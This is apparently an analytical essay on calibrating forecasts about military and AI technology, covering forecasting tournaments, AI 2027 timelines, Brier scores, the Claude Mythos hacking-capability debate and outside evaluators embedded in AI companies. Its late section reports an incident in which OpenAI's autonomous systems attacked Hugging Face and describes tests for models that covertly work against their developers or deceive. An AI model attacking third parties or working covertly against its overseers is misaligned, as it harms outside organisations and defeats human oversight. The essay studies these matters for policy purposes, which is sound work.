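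Governments can sometimes learn that a forecast is wrong without fighting a war. In the early 1960s, American engineers were designing decoys to help the Poseidon missile get past Soviet defences, which they assumed would resemble the American Nike Zeus. In the interview, Tracy describes how a Soviet parade in 1964 revealed a completely different system, which would intercept warheads outside the atmosphere with much larger nuclear explosions. The decoys were too small for Soviet radar to notice, and so close together that one explosion could destroy them along with the warhead. The error was serious, but the engineers discovered it while they could still change the design.

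Peacetime corrections like this depend on someone going back to the original forecast. Tracy says forecasters rarely have to answer for their mistakes, because by the time events prove them wrong, everyone has moved on to the next technology. Some of the people who wrote about what blockchain would do for arms control now write about AI.

### GPS and Amara's law

Some technologies matter much more than people expected, but only after decades. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives the example of GPS, which officials doubted in the 1970s but nearly every mobile American military platform now uses. Lin treats this as an instance of Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

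Lin argues that early forecasts concentrate on direct uses, some of which fail because other necessary technology is not ready. Engineers eventually solve these problems, and people find indirect uses that nobody predicted. Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator, observed that the obvious way to use electricity as a weapon would have been to electrocute enemy troops. Its military value came instead from inventions such as radio, radar and satellites.

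However, Lin illustrates the law without testing it. GPS was a success, and Lin acknowledges that people hear little about innovations that armies tried and dropped. The rail gun and the airborne laser have so far fit only the first half of the law. Kott and Perconti left out unpredicted technologies, which would reveal underestimation, so their results cannot settle whether the law holds.

The law also has no date for when the long run begins, so an advocate of laser weapons can always say that it has not arrived yet. A fair test would compare five-year and twenty-five-year forecasts of the effects of many technologies, including abandoned ones, with what happened.

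### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

Several AI forecasts proved too low within three years, whereas Amara's law predicts overestimates in the short run. The best record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction.

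The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| AI achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
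| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but they also gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. A single mistake, expecting language models to improve more slowly than they did, could explain all four results, so they are stronger evidence of one large misjudgement than of four separate ones.

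These forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' middle estimate was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. An official who responded to the AI results by raising every technology forecast would have made the carbon removal forecasts even less accurate.

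The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100, so a good short-term record is not yet a reason to trust someone's view of extinction risk.

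### From slower than forecast to faster

By 2025 some forecasts were too high. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they used more data and raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

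One of AI 2027's misses was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5 percent. Progress could still be fast while falling short of the scenario, which was much faster than most people expected.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters then began to move their dates earlier. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

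By 10 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

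They now forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The new forecast is an important revision by people who publish their mistakes, but events have not yet tested it. It relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR considered any figure from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The earlier, slower forecasts are not the cautious choice for officials, because the same people have now found evidence that those forecasts were too slow.

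Benchmarks can also become obsolete quickly. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises from competitions that were recent in 2024. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer measure further progress. A 2024 forecast that such exercises would stay beyond AI for a decade would have been proved wrong within about two years.

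### Why capability does not predict effects

A forecast can be right about what a technology can do but wrong about its effects. Hypersonic missiles are fast, but they did not decide the war in Ukraine, while a kit fitted to old bombs had a large effect. *AI 2027* overestimated SWE-bench scores but slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which was about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, compared with the $18 billion predicted.

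However, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news reports that bear on AI forecasts, cites a later report, from October, that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. It also cites a study which found that AI agents helped programmers produce more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

A large speedup in one task can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole job. Suppose writing and reviewing a program each take half the time needed to release it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job takes 55 percent as long as before (5 percent for writing and 50 percent for review), so releases come only about 1.8 times as fast. If the AI also produces more code to review, the gain is smaller. Military staff who must check an AI's targets or battle plans face the same limit.

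However, a bottleneck can disappear. If AI becomes good enough to review its own work, effects that lagged behind capability could arrive quickly. A forecaster should therefore say which human task is holding back the effect and how long that will last.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company gave large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations access to the model so they could secure their software, and offered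 up to $100 million in usage credits.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a prediction in Anthropic's announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the results "could be severe". The prediction includes no date or measure of severity, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

Security writers took Claude Mythos seriously. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* treated the model as a turning point for global security. War on the Rocks compared it to the hacking tools that leaked from the National Security Agency in 2017, which others turned into attacks that cost ten billion dollars. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) expected zero-day attacks to become very common and many attackers to gain abilities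 far beyond their own skills.

Others suspected the claim was marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an expert who said it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know how much people had helped it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. But as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

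### Was Mythos overhyped?

In June, Epoch AI published the most complete review of the public evidence. The review distinguishes between two things an attacker needs to do: find a flaw in software and write an exploit (the code that takes advantage of the flaw).

Anthropic's claim about exploits held up well. Epoch combined about fifteen tests and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch explains that some sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same were often looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

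The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations that Epoch tracked, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262 percent above the 2025 average. But organisations were also spending far more on looking for them, which could have increased the number found even without better models.

The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. A reader commenting on Schneier's article said those models had been shown exactly where to look and often reported flaws in already patched code. Recognising a flaw in a few marked lines is much easier than finding it in a large program.

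The program curl was a harder test, because its developers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws in it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos raised fewer false alarms in general and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, and that its abilities were not just hype. On this evidence, Anthropic was right to claim a leap in exploits, but a leap in finding flaws remained unproven.

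### What the autumn attacks add

By autumn, attacks involving AI had clearly increased. This increase supports Anthropic's prediction that dangerous abilities would spread, but it does not show how severe the results will be.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how fast hacking ability spreads. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI found that in October the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones. They did not necessarily match Mythos, but anyone could download strong hacking tools after only a short delay.

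The rise is much weaker evidence that Mythos itself was a leap. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most attackers probably used other models. A count of attacks also does not show whether attackers found new flaws or used public ones. If they found new flaws, the rise would support Schneier's forecast of common zero-day attacks. Otherwise, it would support only the warning about unskilled attackers.

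Attacks would probably have increased anyway, because AI was already improving quickly at hacking. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, an ordinary model would have matched its skill at exploits by about November. Suppose someone in April saw a 50 percent chance that Mythos was a real leap, and expected more attacks by autumn with 90 percent probability if it was and 70 percent if it was not. The rise in attacks should then increase their estimate that it was a leap only from 50 to 56 percent. Epoch's tests are much better evidence, because they measured the model directly.

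If no catastrophe occurs, that would not prove that Anthropic exaggerated. Its partners used Mythos to find and repair flaws that attackers might otherwise have exploited, so the warning may have reduced the harm Anthropic predicted. Investigators could better judge the warning by recording which model each attacker used and whether the flaw was already public. If most attackers relied on old flaws that victims had not fixed, restricting the strongest models would have prevented few of this autumn's attacks.

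## How forecasts used for AI risk can be calibrated

Officials cannot learn much from a forecast that no event could prove wrong, such as Anthropic's undated warning about the spread of hacking abilities. With a little care and simple arithmetic, analysts can turn most slogans about military AI into forecasts that events could prove wrong.

### From a slogan to a probability

The claim that AI agents will transform how the United States fights can be tested with forecasts about Agent Network, one of Hegseth's seven projects. An analyst could ask whether, by 31 January 2031, at least one American regional command will have used Agent Network to plan real operations for 90 days in a row. The question should name a judge, such as GAO, because the Pentagon might otherwise count a demonstration as use. A separate question should cover reliability, for example whether independent testers will find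 at least 95 percent of the agents' plans workable.

The analyst then ignores everything special about Agent Network and looks for a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. Suppose ten earlier programmes promised to field battle-management software within five years, and three did. That gives a starting probability of 0.3. The ten must include any programmes that the Pentagon cancelled, and the analyst should decide which cases count before looking up how they ended. With only ten cases, a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent could plausibly produce three successes.

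Forecasters should then update on evidence about Agent Network itself. Suppose it passes a field test run by outsiders. If 60 percent of programmes that eventually delivered had passed such a test, as had 20 percent of those that did not, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.56. A contractor's demonstration should count for much less. If 95 percent of the successful programmes and 85 percent of the failures could stage one, it would raise the probability only from 0.56 to 0.59.

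The analyst records the forecast as a probability, such as 0.59, along with the date, the reasons and the evidence that would change the number. Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute because people interpret them differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance, but colleagues who had agreed to the same words had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent.

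### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to score such numbers. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

*Brier score* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*probability* − *outcome*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Here are three forecasters' results for the ten programmes, of which three delivered on time:

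| Forecast | Penalty for the three that delivered | Penalty for the seven that did not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 | 7 × 0.9² = 5.67 | 5.70/10 = 0.57 |
| 0.3 every time | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 | 7 × 0.3² = 0.63 | 2.10/10 = 0.21 |
| 0.6 for the three, 0.2 for the seven | 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 | 7 × 0.2² = 0.28 | 0.76/10 = 0.08 |

The forecaster who said 0.3 every time was perfectly calibrated but didn't help an official choose between programmes. The third forecaster was less well calibrated, since every programme rated 0.6 succeeded, but could tell good programmes from bad ones. Both calibration and the ability to tell programmes apart improve a forecaster's Brier score.

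The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the square of the exaggeration. Stating 0.9 when the true probability is 0.3 therefore adds 0.6², or 0.36, which is the difference between the first two scores in the table. If someone records the scores, a manager who exaggerates to win money will eventually score badly.

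Testers can score machines in the same way. The Air Force's target-recognition program, which reported 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time, would have scored about 0.61. It would have scored 0.19 if it had made the same mistakes but reported 25 percent confidence.

### What the score misses

A forecaster's score on a few cases depends heavily on luck. If ten programmes each have a 30 percent chance of success and their outcomes are independent, five or more will succeed about 15 percent of the time. When that happens, a forecaster who correctly gave each programme a 30 percent chance will score worse than one who gave each 50 percent. This is more likely if the programmes share a budget or a supplier, because they then tend to succeed or fail together.

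Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to evaluate. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening on each of 100 occasions and happens once, a forecaster who said 1 percent each time gets a Brier score of 0.0099, while one who said it was impossible gets 0.0100. The scores are almost identical, even though the second forecaster made a terrible error. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would make the second forecaster's penalty infinite. But neither score can reveal the error until the disaster has happened.

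Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, since an agency could get excellent scores by asking itself easy questions. Some tournaments use an older version of the Brier score that adds the penalties for the event and for its absence, under which every figure here would be twice as large.

### Evidence that the methods work

The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began in 2011. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes how the winning team randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Training in probability, which included the use of reference classes, made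 forecasts more accurate, as did working in groups and putting the top 2 percent of forecasters together. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years.

Those are modest gains from minimal training, and random assignment makes them more convincing than anecdotes about gifted forecasters. But most of the questions had answers within months and concerned elections, treaties and conflicts, where forecasters could find many precedents. The same research programme first identified superforecasters, who later put the chance of AI's mathematics gold medal at 2 percent, so skill in one field does not guarantee skill in another.

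Intelligence analysts can be well calibrated too. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found both calibration and discrimination very good. The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most to policy. An official who discounted every forecast as hype would have made these less accurate. However, the analysts were mostly forecasting political events for a government that wanted an assessment, and they were not trying to sell it a weapon.

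Reference-class forecasting has been used to estimate the cost of large construction projects. The economist Bent Flyvbjerg helped the British transport ministry work out how much to add to promoters' cost estimates, based on what similar projects had cost. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Flyvbjerg describes an early use on a planned Edinburgh tram line. The promoter estimated the cost at £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. Reviewers compared the plan with past rail projects and concluded that the budget would have to be about £400 million to have an 80 percent chance of being enough. Neither figure can be checked, because the city never built the line as then planned. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) provides a better test. It compared the method with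 standard techniques on real projects and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

The Pentagon could do something similar. Based on McNicol's figures, it could add roughly 40 percent to the estimated unit cost of a weapon program that begins when money is tight. But managers would learn to expect this, and one who wanted a final figure of 100 could submit 71. Reviewers would still have to examine the assumptions behind each estimate.

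### Whether advanced AI has a fair reference class

Advocates of military AI can object that these methods compare it with the wrong technologies. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how newer defence companies make this case. They class lasers and rail guns as "artifactual" technologies, which provide raw physical power and improve slowly because physics and factories limit them. They class AI as "architectural", meaning that it gets more out of existing equipment, as the shipping container did. The container was only a steel box, but it reorganised ships, cranes and lorries around a common standard.

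The distinction is a good reason not to forecast AI from the rail gun, the airborne laser and the Strategic Defense Initiative. Those cases would make a poor reference class anyway, because people remember them for their failures. But Lin also points out that large software systems tend to grow out of smaller ones, and that money, organisation and the limits of human understanding constrain them even where physics does not. Military certification, secrecy and testing may also slow companies used to updating commercial software every few weeks. Earlier military software programmes faced all these constraints, so they remain a fair starting point for a forecast about Agent Network. An analyst can raise the probability if AI companies show they can deliver faster.

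An advocate who says a project is too new to compare with anything may also be committing the planning fallacy, since almost every programme is new in some way.

The objection is much stronger for AI that outperforms people at everything. An analyst might compare it with past predictions of human-level AI, with earlier inventions that changed whole economies, or with the recent trend in AI test scores. Suppose these comparisons give probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 that such AI will arrive within some period. Their average is 0.28, but it depends almost entirely on which comparisons the analyst chose and how they weighted them. Reporting it as though it came from a count of similar cases would be misleading.

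Analysts can improve on a guess by reporting the whole range of estimates and checking whether a decision would change within it. They can also forecast events that should come first, such as whether AI will double the speed of a company's research by a given date, and revise the long-range estimate as the outcomes become known. These methods will not settle whether a superhuman system would have the aims its developers intended, because there is no set of such systems from which to calculate a frequency.

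### Milestones and independent reviews

Even an accurate forecast can be useless if nobody has to act on it. Lin proposes "go" or "no-go" funding decisions at fixed milestones. Officials would release the next sum only if a technology had reached a stated level of maturity, for instance on the scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from basic principles to a system proven in use. Independent reviewers and "red teams", which attack a plan to find its weaknesses, would examine the programme early and repeatedly. Advocates would also have to define the period over which officials should judge their promises. Lin suggests that it might run from the first commitment of resources to full operational capability, because testing and early use routinely expose problems that do not appear in a demonstration.

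For Agent Network, a 2028 milestone might be that independent testers judge 80 percent of its plans workable in a large exercise. Officials should write down beforehand what they will do if the figure is only 60 percent. Otherwise they will be tempted to lower the requirement once they have spent the money.

These measures can fail. Strategic Computing's dated milestones led its main contractor to design for the demonstrations, and the Defense Science Board reviewed the programme only after Congress had funded it. A reviewer therefore needs to choose some of the test conditions and report before officials commit to a programme. Lin supports the proposed measures with general reasoning and research on expertise and overconfidence, but does not compare programmes that did and did not use them. The measures would also take time, which matters when commercial AI improves every few months.

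For cheaper systems, Lin recommends that the units that would use them run many small experiments. Lin estimates that less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's $384.3 billion for procurement and research in the 2026 budget year goes to locally driven innovation. Small experiments would also help calibrate forecasts, because a hundred trials with recorded predictions would give forecasters far more results to learn from than one large programme that takes 12 years.

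### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Forecasts about the most capable AI are hard to score because much of the evidence is inside the companies that build it. Evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while a company is still using it internally. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

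After that attack became public, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the non-profit evaluator METR had begun this work. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

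METR's first results show why access matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version expressed more doubt. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A probability would have been better still, because a company could write "not yet" whether it was 55 or 95 percent sure that the speedup was below two.

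In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's judgement that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees about a warning sign, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company has a reason to decide such a close call in its own favour, so a second opinion is valuable even when it does not change the overall conclusion.

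Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they rested on the removed evidence. Secrecy mattered less in METR's earlier study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

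Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority, while METR is there by invitation. In September, before the terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR's social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict the company, though not on a question that would have stopped a product.

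OpenAI began with narrower terms. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out terms that differ noticeably from METR's at Anthropic:

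| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from the company's models, including faster AI research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
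| Main limit on publication | Anthropic can require redactions of agreed kinds | Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage people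 who know of a problem from coming forward. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Even full access would not guarantee a sound result. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman has pointed out that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. The software around a model can also make a weak model outperform a stronger one, so a forecast should specify whether it concerns the model alone or the complete agent.

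### Who would score secret forecasts

Like AI companies, defence ministries keep many of their most important forecasts secret, so outsiders without a security clearance cannot see the questions. If the office that made a forecast also scores it, it can overlook its failures or interpret a vague question generously.

Forecasts can be scored even when they are secret. Mandel and Barnes scored real intelligence reports and published the results without releasing the reports. American intelligence agencies also ran a classified prediction market in the 2010s, where officials with clearances bet on events. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found the market more accurate than written intelligence reports on the same questions. Mandel (2019) replied that it was too soon to tell, partly because other analysts had read the reports and guessed what probabilities the writers meant. This guessing would have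 been unnecessary if the writers had stated their own probabilities.

Under Transluce's agreement, the public will receive an edited report, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. A ministry could likewise give its forecasts and their outcomes to cleared auditors who report to the legislature. The auditors could publish only the number of forecasts, the average Brier score and how often the events forecast at each probability happened. They should choose some of the questions themselves, so that the ministry cannot improve its record by picking easy ones.

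The ministry could also prove that it had not altered its forecasts. It would run each one through a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that changes completely if anyone edits the text, and publish the codes immediately. It would add random characters to each text before hashing it so that nobody could recover the forecast by guessing. Years later, the auditors could confirm that the texts matched the codes. They would have to check every code, or the ministry could reveal only its successes.

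Some forecasts would still be impossible to score, because a warning can prevent the attack it predicts. Auditors could partly avoid this problem by asking for forecasts of what a rival will build or test, because a warning is less likely to change that within a few months.

### When a better probability changes the decision

A precaution can still be worth buying when the danger was exaggerated. Suppose it costs 1 unit and would fully prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying whenever the probability of the loss is above 1 percent, so an official who learns that an estimate of 30 percent should have been 10 percent should still buy it.

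Few precautions are so simple. If one prevents only a quarter of the expected loss, the threshold rises to 4 percent. A precaution that takes time may also create a danger of its own. Say that three months of alignment testing would add 5 percentage points to the chance that a rival gains a lead, which would also cost 100 units. The testing then costs 6 units in all, 1 directly and 5 in added risk. In general, a precaution pays when

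*p* > (*c* + *d*) / (*eL*)

where *p* is the probability of the loss, *L* its size, *c* the direct cost, *d* the expected cost of delay and *e* the share of the loss that the precaution prevents.

| Precaution | Pays above | At 30 percent | At 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully effective, no risk from delay | 1% | Buy | Buy |
| Prevents a quarter of the loss, no risk from delay | 4% | Buy | Buy |
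| Fully effective, delay costs 5 | 6% | Buy | Buy |
| Prevents a quarter of the loss, delay costs 5 | 24% | Buy | Do not buy |

In the last row, correcting the forecast of alignment risk from 30 to 10 percent reverses the decision to test. But the forecast of China's AI may be inflated too. If delay would add only 1 percentage point to China's chance of a lead, the total loss from testing is 2 units, and testing is worthwhile when alignment risk is above 8 percent. The official should therefore still test at 10 percent. An official who corrects only the forecast of alignment risk will wrongly decide not to.

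Calibration also matters when money is short. A ministry that can afford only one of two equally good precautions should choose the one against the more likely loss. If calibration lowers the estimated probability of one loss from 30 percent to 10 percent, that loss may rank below another estimated at 20 percent.

The threshold becomes less helpful as the possible loss grows. If losing control of an AI system would cost 100,000 units, a fully effective precaution costing 1 unit would be worth taking at any probability above 0.001 percent. No one could use a record of past forecasts to check whether an estimate of 0.001 percent was right. Even a precaution that prevented only a hundredth of the loss would, at the same price, be worth taking above 0.1 percent. Officials would learn more by testing whether the precaution works at all than by arguing over the probability of disaster.
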